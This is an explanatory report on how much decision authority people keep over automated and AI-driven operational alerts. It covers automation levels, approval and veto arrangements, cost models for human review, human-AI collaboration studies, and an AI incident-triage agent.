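# Human Decision Authority over AI-Driven Operational Alerts

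## From sensor to action: what an alert system does and who decides

Companies use automated systems to monitor more equipment, software, payments and stock than their staff could check by hand. When the readings suggest trouble, the system sends somebody a message. Many of these systems also recommend a response, and some carry it out without waiting for approval. Decision authority is the recognised right to choose the action and the practical power to carry it out or stop it. How much of that authority people keep is a design choice, sometimes made through a single menu setting.

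An alert is a message from an automated system that a condition may need a person's attention. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company's engineers monitor its services, similarly defines an alert as a notification for a human to read, sent to a ticket queue, an email inbox or a pager. A temperature reading in a log is only data, as is a line on a dashboard that someone may or may not look at.

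Alerts are used in very different kinds of work. Walmart's *Retail, Rewired* (2025) describes a technician in Somerset, Kentucky, who gets a phone message that a refrigerated case is likely to fail, although nothing about it looks wrong. The warning comes from the store's "digital twin", a software model updated with live readings, and can come up to two weeks before the failure. In IT operations, an example from Google is a warning that a database will fill its hard drive in about four hours. For payments, Wolters Kluwer (2025), a publishing and software company, describes an expense system that automatically approves or denies claims that meet preset criteria and sends the rest to a designated reviewer. Walmart's merchandising teams use a tool named Wally, which combines sales, inventory and demand figures and highlights products that are running low so that the teams can contact suppliers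 about them.

An alert does not have to propose an action. The database warning does not specify a response, so an engineer might delete old files, add storage or move the data elsewhere. If the software adds "delete last month's logs", it has made a recommendation, a specific action that the system proposes in response to a condition. The Kentucky technician's message falls somewhere between the two, since it came with a work order and a list of the parts he would need.

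### The four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four functions that together cover the path from a sensor reading to a repaired freezer. Information acquisition is gathering readings and records. Information analysis is using them to assess what is wrong, how likely it is and how soon it will cause harm. Decision and action selection is choosing a response, and action implementation is carrying it out. A designer can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others.

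Walmart's refrigeration monitoring shows how the level of automation can differ between stages of the same system. Radhakrishnan (2021) reports in *How Walmart Leverages IoT to Keep Your Ice Cream Frozen* that connected devices in the company's US stores send almost 1.5 billion messages a day. Across some 4,600 stores, that is more than 300,000 per store, far too many for anyone to read, so software collects them and picks out the anomalies. Signals that need a closer look go to a maintenance team, which decides whether to give a store employee a task, fix a network connection, send a technician, or change the equipment's settings remotely. In those cases, software handles data acquisition and most of the analysis, and people select the action.

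Implementation can be highly automatic even when selection is not. When Walmart changed its store hours early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it also had to change the schedules for heating, cooling and refrigeration. Changing them on site would have taken hundreds of hours. After people had decided what the equipment should do, the company used its network to change the settings in many stores at once, as Radhakrishnan recounts.

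Acquisition and analysis often share one name. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls them "information automation" and includes filtering, distributing and transforming data, along with confidence estimates and integrity checks. A related term, information flow, covers collecting, combining, ranking and delivering facts about a condition, but stops before choosing an action.

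The habit of grading automation by level is older than the four functions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the scale that began with them has since spread to many other fields. The FAA chapter prints a later version with ten levels. From least automatic to most, they run as follows:

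1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action if the user approves.
6. It gives the user a limited time to veto, then carries out the action.
7. It acts, then informs the user.
8. It acts, and informs the user only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the user only if its own rules call for that.
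10. It acts with no human intervention.

Almost all of this scale concerns how actions are selected and implemented. A monitoring system could gather and analyse every reading in a building and still sit at level 1, because it offers no help with choosing an action. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The broader term "degree of automation" covers both how much of the path from sensing to acting the system performs and how independently it does so.

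### An invented freezer chain

Suppose a grocery chain runs 2,000 freezers. The chain and all its figures are invented. Each freezer has sensors that measure the air temperature, whether the door is open, and how much electric current the compressor (the pump that drives the cooling) draws. A program called a fault detector uses these readings to estimate whether a freezer has a fault. Each freezer also has a backup compressor.

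The detector's output can lead to three actions. The first is to start the backup compressor with a network command, which takes a few seconds and can be undone later. The second is to move the stock to a different freezer, which takes two employees about an hour. The third is to discard the stock, which cannot be undone once the food is in the waste container.

By 2:10 one morning, the air in freezer 1,140 has warmed from −20 °C to −13 °C over forty minutes. The steps below describe what happens next, by function.

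Acquisition runs continuously, with the sensors taking a reading every minute and sending it to the detector. In a shop with no automation, an employee would do this a few times a day with a thermometer and a clipboard.

The detector compares the readings with the freezer's usual pattern. Warm air alone could mean an open door or a routine defrost, but the door is shut, no defrost is due, and the compressor is drawing almost no current. The detector therefore flags a probable compressor failure and estimates that the stock will start to thaw at about 5:00. The system sends this to the night manager's phone as the alert. So far, the system has automated only the flow of information.

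Now a person or the system has to choose an action. The night manager might remember that the next freezer is half empty and have the stock moved there. Or the software might display "start the backup compressor" beneath the alert, giving the manager a recommendation as well as a warning. A manager who rejects that recommendation and moves the stock instead has made an override. An override is a person's decision to reject or change what the system recommended or set by default.

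Implementation depends on the action. The backup compressor starts when the freezer's controller executes a command, and the falling temperature confirms that it worked. Moving the stock requires people with trolleys, but those people do not necessarily make the decision. If the software books the move and sends it to two employees as a task they may not refuse, the software has selected the action and the employees only implement it.

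### Four arrangements, and what silence means in each

A company can divide selection and implementation between people and the system in four main ways. The table applies each to the backup compressor in freezer 1,140.

| Arrangement | What the system does | Who must act for the compressor to start | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Sends the alert, perhaps with a recommendation | The manager, who chooses the action and starts it | The compressor stays off and the stock thaws |
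| Approval gate | Prepares the start command and holds it | The manager, who consents | The compressor stays off and the stock thaws |
| Veto arrangement | Announces that the compressor will start in ten minutes | Nobody; the manager must act to prevent it | The compressor starts at the end of the ten minutes |
| Fully automatic | Starts the compressor at once, and may report it | Nobody | The compressor is already running |

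An advisory system changes nothing in operations until a person chooses and starts an action. Levels 2 to 4 of the FAA scale are advisory, as was the read-only mode in an earlier version of the Azure SRE Agent, an AI system that maintains cloud software. According to Microsoft, the agent in that mode could inspect applications, report on them and recommend actions.

At an approval gate, level 5, the system prepares an action and carries it out only if a person consents. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes such a gate, called Review mode, in the same product. In its example, the agent traces a slow application to high memory use. It proposes a restart, warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and displays Approve and Deny buttons. Payment software also uses approval gates. BILL, a maker of bill-payment software, gives the example of a company that requires two approvers for any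 bill of $1,000 or more. A $1,500 bill then waits until both have approved it.

Advisory systems and approval gates have the same outcome when nobody responds, but they require different amounts of work from someone who does. An advisory system leaves the night manager to decide what to do, find the control and operate it, whereas an approval gate needs only one tap. That saves time at 2:10 in the morning, but it also makes it easier to approve an action without checking it, which is one form of automation bias.

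Under a veto arrangement (level 6), the system acts unless a person stops it in time. Silence counts as consent, so the compressor starts whether the manager read the message and agreed or was asleep. The length of the countdown therefore strongly affects how much authority the manager has. Ten minutes may be enough for a manager at a desk but useless to one driving between stores.

A fully automatic system acts without waiting for anyone. This category covers levels 7 to 10, which differ only in what people learn afterwards. In Microsoft's Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the slow application and then reports the restart. People can override the system only afterwards, by reversing the action or switching the automation off, and they can't reverse the discarding of stock.

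Aviation has its own names for much the same distinctions. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, uses "management-by-consent" for automation that cannot act without the pilot's explicit agreement, which is an approval gate. It uses "management-by-exception" for automation that can start actions on its own, which is closest to the veto arrangement. The survey lists full automation separately.

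### Who holds the decision

These arrangements apply to individual actions, so one system can contain several. The expense software that Wolters Kluwer describes automatically handles claims that its rules can settle and leaves the rest to a reviewer. In Microsoft's product, an administrator sets the mode separately for each response plan, which is a set of instructions for one kind of incident. Review mode has Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on cloud infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post messages to staff without approval unless the customer adds further controls. A new agent starts in Review mode, but the documentation gives Autonomous as the default for an individual incident response plan, so a customer who knows only the first default could be wrong about who decides.

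Decision authority requires both the right and the power to act, so a button alone does not confer it. Microsoft requires an agent to have permission to reach a resource and, in Review mode, approval to act on it. Only people with the administrator role can give that approval. Suppose company policy makes the night manager responsible for the freezers, but the manager has no administrator account. When the alert arrives, the manager has the right to start the backup compressor but not the power. A contractor who still has an old administrator password has the power but not the right. The FAA chapter addresses the power to act with a rule that automation should allow manual override. It accepts automation that blocks a user's action only where the user has too little time to decide.

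The freezer chain has to decide which functions to automate for each action. Acquisition and analysis serve all three actions, so each needs one setting. Selection and implementation need a separate setting for each action, because starting a compressor and throwing away food may call for different treatment. That makes eight settings in all. The chain also has to name someone who answers for the result of each action, including on nights when nobody picks up the phone. Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging such combinations of settings first by their effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by criteria such as the reliability of the automation and the severity of the consequences of its decisions and actions.

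## Deciding which actions the system may take by itself

Parasuraman and colleagues' criteria become usable once a company applies them to one action at a time. The freezer chain's fault detector might be good enough to start a compressor and nowhere near good enough to throw away food, even if it is wrong equally often about both. For each action that the system could take, the chain can ask six questions, in this order:

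1. How much time is there? If the harm will arrive before a competent person could read the alert and respond, the system has to act alone.
2. Can anyone undo the action? A wrongly started compressor wastes a little electricity until somebody switches it off, but discarded food is lost.
3. What does a wrong action cost? The figure should include lost customers and any danger to people, as well as wasted labour and goods.
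4. Do people know anything that the system does not? The night manager may know that a cleaner has unplugged freezer 1,140.
5. Can people tell when the system is wrong? They need something to check its output against, and the skill to do it.
6. How many of these decisions will there be? One person can think about ten a night, but not about a thousand.

The answer about time can settle the matter on its own. Otherwise, the chain has to compare what review costs with what it saves.

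### The cost comparison

Let e_a be the system's error rate, meaning the share of its proposed actions that are wrong. Let e_h be the error rate after a person has reviewed the proposals, and C the cost of one wrong action. If the system acts alone, errors cost an average of e_a × C per decision. With review they cost e_h × C, but the company also pays for the reviewer's labour and for the delay while the action waits. Review therefore pays when

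(e_a − e_h) × C > cost of labour and delay

Suppose the detector proposes the wrong action 10% of the time, and human review reduces that to 4% but costs $15 per decision in labour and delay. Review then prevents six wrong actions per hundred decisions. If a wrong action costs C on average, review saves 0.06 × C per decision and breaks even when C is $15 ÷ 0.06, or $250.

| Action | Cost of a wrong action | Saving from review, per decision | Cost of review, per decision | Who decides |
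|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the backup compressor | $2 | $0.12 | $15 | The system |
| Move the stock | $400 | $24 | $15 | A person |
| Discard the stock | $3,000 | $180 | $15 | A person |

If the detector proposed 10,000 compressor starts a year, the chain would spend $150,000 reviewing them and save only $1,200 by preventing 600 wrong starts. If it proposed 200 discards, the chain would spend $3,000 on review and save $36,000 of good food.

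The case for having a manager review stock moves is much weaker, with a net gain of only $9 per decision, and it depends on which mistakes the manager makes. Out of 100 proposed moves, ten are wrong. A manager who stops seven of those but also refuses one necessary move leaves four errors, which is the 4% in the example. The formula assigns each error a cost of $400. If the refused move let more than $1,300 of food spoil, reviewing all 100 moves would no longer produce a net gain. The chain can reduce that risk by having the detector repeat the alert as the air warms, so that a manager who wrongly refuses at 2:15 can reconsider well before the stock thaws at 5:00.

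The comparison also assumes that errors occur independently, but a bad software update could make the detector wrong about all 2,000 freezers on the same night. Two thousand needless compressor starts would cost $4,000, while the same number of needless moves would cost $800,000. Even for cheap actions, it makes sense to cap how many the system may take in an hour without a person's approval.

Once the chain has left a decision to people, it still has to choose between an advisory system and an approval gate. Moving stock suits an advisory system, since the manager knows which neighbouring freezers have room. Discarding stock is a yes-or-no decision, so an approval gate could work, provided that someone first puts a thermometer into the food, because the detector measures only the air temperature.

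### Reviewers who approve everything

If the night manager taps Approve on every alert, the wrong actions go through along with the right ones. Review then leaves the error rate unchanged, so e_a − e_h is zero and no value of C justifies the $15 the chain spends on each review, even for discards.

Milder carelessness also changes which actions are worth reviewing. If review reduced the error rate only to 8%, the break-even cost would rise to $750, and the chain would do better to automate stock moves. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing stock moves costs more than it saves once the error rate after review, e_h, exceeds 6.25%. Reviewing discards is worthwhile until e_h reaches 9.5%, so even rather poor reviewers can be worth having for expensive actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, proposes checking whether operators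 ever override the machine, because an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its decisions.

People can also miss errors while looking for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident while missing defects with no visible signs, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. The night manager would make the same mistake by seeing −13 °C on the temperature display and approving. The display shows that the air is warm, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show whether the compressor has failed.

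A weak reviewer may even do more damage than a weak detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food-assistance payments, in which AI flags suspect cases and staff correct them. In one design, staff also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Failed corrections do more harm in that design than missed flags, because a case the AI missed can still come up in an ordinary review, while a flagged case is not reviewed again after a failed correction. Failed corrections also take up staff time.

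The money for review could instead go into a better system, which would lower e_a. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer rather than a human. On 20 sets of company accounts, a weaker model's drafts plus a review cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone and took about three times as long. No errors got through either way. The experiment didn't directly test human review, but the freezer chain has the same option. If a second temperature sensor cut the detector's error rate from 10% to 5%, a review that lowered it further to 4% would save only $4 per stock move, less than the $15 the review costs.

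### When review improves decisions

A company can measure e_a before it lets the system act, by recording what the system would have done and checking the outcome. The effect of reviewers is harder to predict, and experiments show that it can be negative.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. The combinations did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as someone at an approval gate does, the gap between the combination and the better of the two was −0.27.

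People and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to how companies handle alerts.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a single experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's help 90%. Adding people raised the error rate on hotel reviews from 27% to 31%, so in the cost comparison, paying them to check would lose money at any C. On birds, it cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so at $15 a decision,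 review would be worth paying for if an error cost more than about $88. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of these settings were not operational, and the authors warn that the tasks and designs researchers choose may not represent AI in practical use. A night manager can check a freezer alert by looking inside the freezer, but a participant sorting bird photographs has no similar way to check. Some field experiments have measured what happens when staff override real recommendations, and a company would learn more about its own workplace by measuring this there. Still, the finding suggests that a company should first check whether its staff, working without the system, make more mistakes than the system does. If they do, it should not assume that their review will help.

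One reason a person's approval might still help is that the person may know something the AI does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models an imperfect decision-maker who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. A manager makes this mistake if they read the air temperature and then feel more certain because a detector using the same sensor agrees. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone because their mistakes tended to cancel out. However, those gains came from pooling several judgements, which is different from asking one tired person to approve a machine's judgement.

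Reviewers may also get better if they find out how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which any participants were told the correct answers as they went along. Where people received explanations of the AI's output but no such feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could account for the contrast. The freezer chain could easily try this by sending the repair technician's finding to the manager who made the decision.

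Within one type of action, a company can also let the system handle some cases by itself and send others to a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. The model's estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true. When its estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants still got 62% right. When its estimates were close to 0% or 100%, participants were less accurate than the model alone, mainly because they had too much faith in their own information.

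The best policy automated the decision on every statement that the model rated below 33% or above 69% and left the rest to people. The table compares the policy's accuracy with that of the alternatives.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, without its estimate | 74.7% |
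| The AI when confident; people otherwise, with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI therefore worked better than having people review everything. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases left to them made almost no difference. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy gave people a far smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. A division of work that suits one version of a system can thus waste labour with the next.

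For the freezers, this would mean setting e_a by the detector's confidence in each move instead of using one average. If reviewers still got 4% of stock moves wrong, reviewing a move would be worthwhile only if the detector's chance of error on it was above 7.75%. The chain could then automate the moves with the lowest stated chance of error, once it had evidence that the stated probabilities were accurate. Average accuracy is not enough evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability target.

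### What happens when the automation breaks down

So far the comparison has covered a system that works but makes mistakes. Sometimes a system stops working completely, and people who have relied on it for months have to do its job by hand. If more automation makes them worse at doing that job, this counts against letting the system act by itself.

The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of its four authors, later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for degree of automation. They call the meta-analysis's main finding the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

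Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. This rank correlation runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation. The average across experiments was +0.51 for routine work, when the automation was functioning, and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over the task. More automation also went with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer awareness of what was going on (−0.29).

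The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automation of information analysis with automation that also helped select the action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The paper suggests that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so someone who has stopped choosing has more to catch up on when the system fails. It recommends keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern.

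That result is the main empirical reason for automating the flow of information while leaving the decision to people, but it is weaker than the −0.90 correlation suggests. The correlations use ranks, so they show which condition did better but not by how much. The analysts chose the six experiments after seeing the overall results. Judging by their table of results, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both share authors with the meta-analysis. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

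Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), based their objection on those four studies. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one study and better in another, while two found no effect. They added their own unpublished experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, in which routine performance did not change and awareness improved. They concluded that the pattern might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there was little evidence for it in complex work. Their doubts grew out of simulator experiments dating back to 1997, which they list in a talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

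*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) describes an experiment in which licensed nuclear plant crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator. As the degree of automation rose, the crews became more aware of the situation, and their handling of failures did not get measurably worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. One would expect good software to help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference. The operators reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and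 Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion.

The reply is right that a broken valve is a poor test of what happens when the software fails. But that leaves the claim about experienced staff untested, and most companies' alerts go to experienced staff. Later experiments add detail but don't settle this, because they too used simplified simulations. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and for the other half, it changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. In both groups it missed six of the 30 conflicts. Students whose software had been changing altitudes took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to fix the conflicts it missed, but they fixed about as many.

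Automating only the information carries its own risk. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar simulation with 192 participants and a single failure. People with both highlighting and automatic conflict resolution noticed a failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than people with automatic resolution alone, as long as the highlighting still worked. When people had only highlighting and it failed, they were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the conflict than people whose automatic resolution had failed. Those with only highlighting had apparently stopped looking at aircraft that were not highlighted.

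Given the results of both experiments, an automatic compressor start for the freezers needs a separate check. If the start command fails, an alert based on air temperature can still reach the night manager, as long as the alert does not depend on the same software. With a temperature alarm in the freezer's own controller, the chain can automate the start without relying on anyone to notice that the compressor did not start.

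### When people are too slow

Some harms happen faster than a person can respond. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 42 metres before braking. An emergency braking system has to brake without asking the driver for approval, because waiting for an answer would make it useless.

In less obvious cases, a company can calculate whether a person has time to decide. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Last Time To Decide for decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic control. It is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. The stock in freezer 1,140 will start to thaw at 5:00 and moving it takes an hour, so the manager has to decide by 4:00. The alert came at 2:10, which leaves 110 minutes. If the detector had predicted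 thawing at 3:15, the manager would have had five minutes.

The company then compares that window with how long its reviewers take. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that if a competent reviewer needs longer than the window, the system should act within limits that people have set in advance instead of waiting for approval. The paper suggests watching the median review time, but half of all reviews take longer than that, so a chain that wants its managers to answer in time on nearly every night should look at the slowest reviews.

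If a needed move comes too late, the chain loses $3,000 of food. Since 90% of proposed moves are needed, a late answer costs $2,700 on average, while review brings a net gain of $9. One late answer in 300 would cancel that gain, unless the $15 already accounts for late answers. The chain can leave decisions on stock moves to people only if an unanswered alert goes quickly to someone else.

Protective shutdowns should be automatic for the same reason, though people can still decide first where time allows. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an overloaded power line, which heats up and expands. An alarm alerts operators that they have a limited time to redirect the power. If they don't redirect it in time, the line disconnects automatically.

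When review is impossible, the choice is between automatic action and no action. Automatic action is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than its mistakes cause, which can be true even of a system that is usually wrong. Suppose each freezer has a cut-out that switches off a jammed compressor before its wiring overheats. A needless shutdown costs $50, and a fire costs $20,000. If nine out of ten shutdowns were needless, those nine would cost $450 and the tenth would prevent a fire. Night managers would not tolerate that error rate in alerts they had to get up to answer, but a cut-out that resets itself doesn't need anyone to respond.

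People keep some authority over such actions by setting the rules. They choose the current at which the cut-out trips and can decide whether a compressor that keeps tripping should go back into service. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for highly automated railway rescheduling, in which the system reroutes trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust the priorities and delay thresholds it follows.

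Poor design sometimes causes a shortage of time. Grid operators plan preventive measures for problems they can foresee, so that they have fewer decisions to make in an emergency. The freezer chain can gain time by starting the backup compressor, its least expensive action. If the compressor starts automatically at 2:10 and the air begins to cool, the 4:00 deadline for moving the stock no longer applies, and the manager can send someone to look at the freezer before deciding what to do with the food.

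## Automating the flow of information without automating the decision

If the night manager has until 4:00 to decide whether to move the food, every minute spent finding out what is wrong leaves less time for the decision. Software can do most of this investigation by collecting readings, merging duplicate alerts, linking related events, testing competing explanations, looking up who is responsible, and writing a brief with links to the evidence. These steps don't move the food, but they affect which options the manager considers.

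### From readings to a brief

In a harder case at the invented freezer chain, a circuit breaker trips in one store at 2:10 a.m. and cuts power to the compressors in twelve freezers. The backup compressors are on the same circuit, so starting them does nothing. The detector repeats each alert every five minutes, and by 2:35 the manager has received 72 messages about probable compressor failures.

The system can't explain this from the freezer readings alone. It also needs the store's electricity meter data, a list of which freezers share a circuit, the maintenance calendar and the repair history. A post from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, sorts the equivalent information about software into four kinds: changes to the code, the actual state of the infrastructure, live signals such as error rates, and what staff know from experience. The post recounts the author's 2 a.m.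 call with eight suppliers whose dashboards all showed green. The cause was in a subcontractor's network data, which nobody had connected to any monitoring.

Merging turns the six messages about each freezer into one, which leaves twelve. Linking then uses the circuit list to group the twelve into a single event. A system that doesn't link alerts can keep people busy with symptoms rather than the cause. In 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the crew dealt with a flood of alerts for more than 90 minutes. The monitoring system often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced.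 The crew found a workable landing plan only after they set the alerts aside and asked what still worked.

Twelve compressors may have failed at once, the store may have lost power, a breaker may have tripped, or the data link may be sending false readings. A broken link would probably have disturbed the door readings too, but they look normal. A power cut would have put the lights out, but the meter shows they are on. The breaker is the best remaining explanation, so the chain needs an electrician. If the system had stopped at its first explanation, it would have called a refrigeration technician.

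The system looks up the electrician on call and sends the brief to the night manager, who has authority over the stock. The brief gives the number of freezers, the probable cause, the time thawing will start and the electrician's phone number. Each statement links to the readings behind it. The brief does not recommend what to do with the stock.

Mosier and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment that gives one reason to be careful about adding a recommendation. Pilots flying in icing conditions had a display that showed either where the ice was or what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, pilots given instructions did worse than pilots given only the ice's location.

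### The Kiro team's investigator

The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an AI agent to investigate alarms. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, described the agent in August 2026 in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. The agent runs on Kiro, so the team is describing its own product, and Somarouthu gives no figure for how often the diagnoses were right.

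At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of the AI models that Kiro uses were stopping partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started a session of the agent. The agent measured the problem, classified it and checked possible explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, there was a brief on the ticket. It attributed the stalled responses to either a software bug or the scaling of capacity, described the effect on customers, gave the evidence against other explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it, weighed the remaining question and answered in one sentence.

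By recommending a step, the brief went a little beyond the flow of information, but the arrangement was still advisory.

The agent has 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation. It starts with only an index of them and opens the one that matches the ticket. When a judgement is unclear, the system puts the same question to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. The agent must also rule out competing explanations before it states a conclusion, and Somarouthu says this rule helped more than any model upgrade. Separate automatic checks catch arithmetic errors, duplicates and mistakes about whether an alarm is still active. Every claim in a brief links to the query that produced it.

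A week before the Sunday alarm, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting an entire model. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups of servers. That pointed to uneven quotas between the groups, and checking the quotas exposed a bug in software the team depended on. An engineer could have done the same work, but probably not during a weekend incident.

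In a representative month, the agent completes about 250 investigations without supervision, at a median of 13.6 minutes each. It only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team has a separate rule for each of the other actions. The agent may draft a code change without asking, because a person will review the draft. Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity.

Somarouthu also reports two failures. In the first, one outdated line in a reference document led to errors in several tickets before a person noticed. The second involved the store of engineers' corrections, which the system supplies to every later session. The software saved whatever text was waiting when a session ended, so interrupted sessions stored raw ticket comments as corrections, and the agent treated them as lessons in later sessions. The team now checks the format of each entry before saving it and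 removes bad ones every night. When a session goes wrong, engineers look for the document that misled the agent and correct it.

Both errors spread because every session reads the same material. A wrong line in a shared document can spoil every ticket that depends on it, while an engineer's mistaken belief might spoil only one night's tickets. Because the tickets all repeat the same error, it also looks like a confirmed fact. At the freezer chain, an outdated circuit list could put the wrong breaker in every brief about a store, so the brief should show when somebody last checked the list.

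### How often the diagnosis is right

Several research groups have measured how well AI diagnoses software failures. The table gives a main result from each of five tests published or updated in 2026. The scores can't be compared because the tests count different things as success.

| Source | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Name a component that caused the failure as its first answer | 88.9% (best run) |
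| Wang and colleagues | Name the faulty component and the type of fault | 78% and 68% (best scores on two applications) |
| Artificial Analysis | Find every responsible component without naming others | 56.2% (best model) |
| Fang and colleagues | Name the exact set of causes | 20.7% (average of 11 models) |
| Fu and colleagues | Repair the system safely | 64.3% (best configuration) |

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, on 90 failures from eight public datasets, each with data from before and during the failure. Three simple set-ups, which left the investigation or at least the reasoning to the model, averaged 65% to 77% on three mid-tier models. Published diagnosis agents with partly fixed procedures scored 16% to 53%, and statistical methods 6% to 39%. The best run used GPT-6.1 Sol and took 277 seconds and about 26 cents per case.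 At that run's accuracy, a team with 250 investigations a month would get about 28 briefs that named the wrong component first.

Models find the right component more often than they can explain the failure. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models named at least one correct component in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified chain of causes in only 61.5%. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 failures and recorded which evidence each model collected. On the two applications in the test, GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. People who rely on a brief can't distinguish a correct diagnosis with missing evidence from a lucky guess.

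Models do worse when they have little to investigate. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gave them written incident reports and asked for the cause and the remedy. They often left out important technical details or made up plausible causes. In one case, a model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers.

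Accuracy is rising on at least one of these tests. When Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May, the leading models all scored below 50%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, the 56.2% shown in the table.

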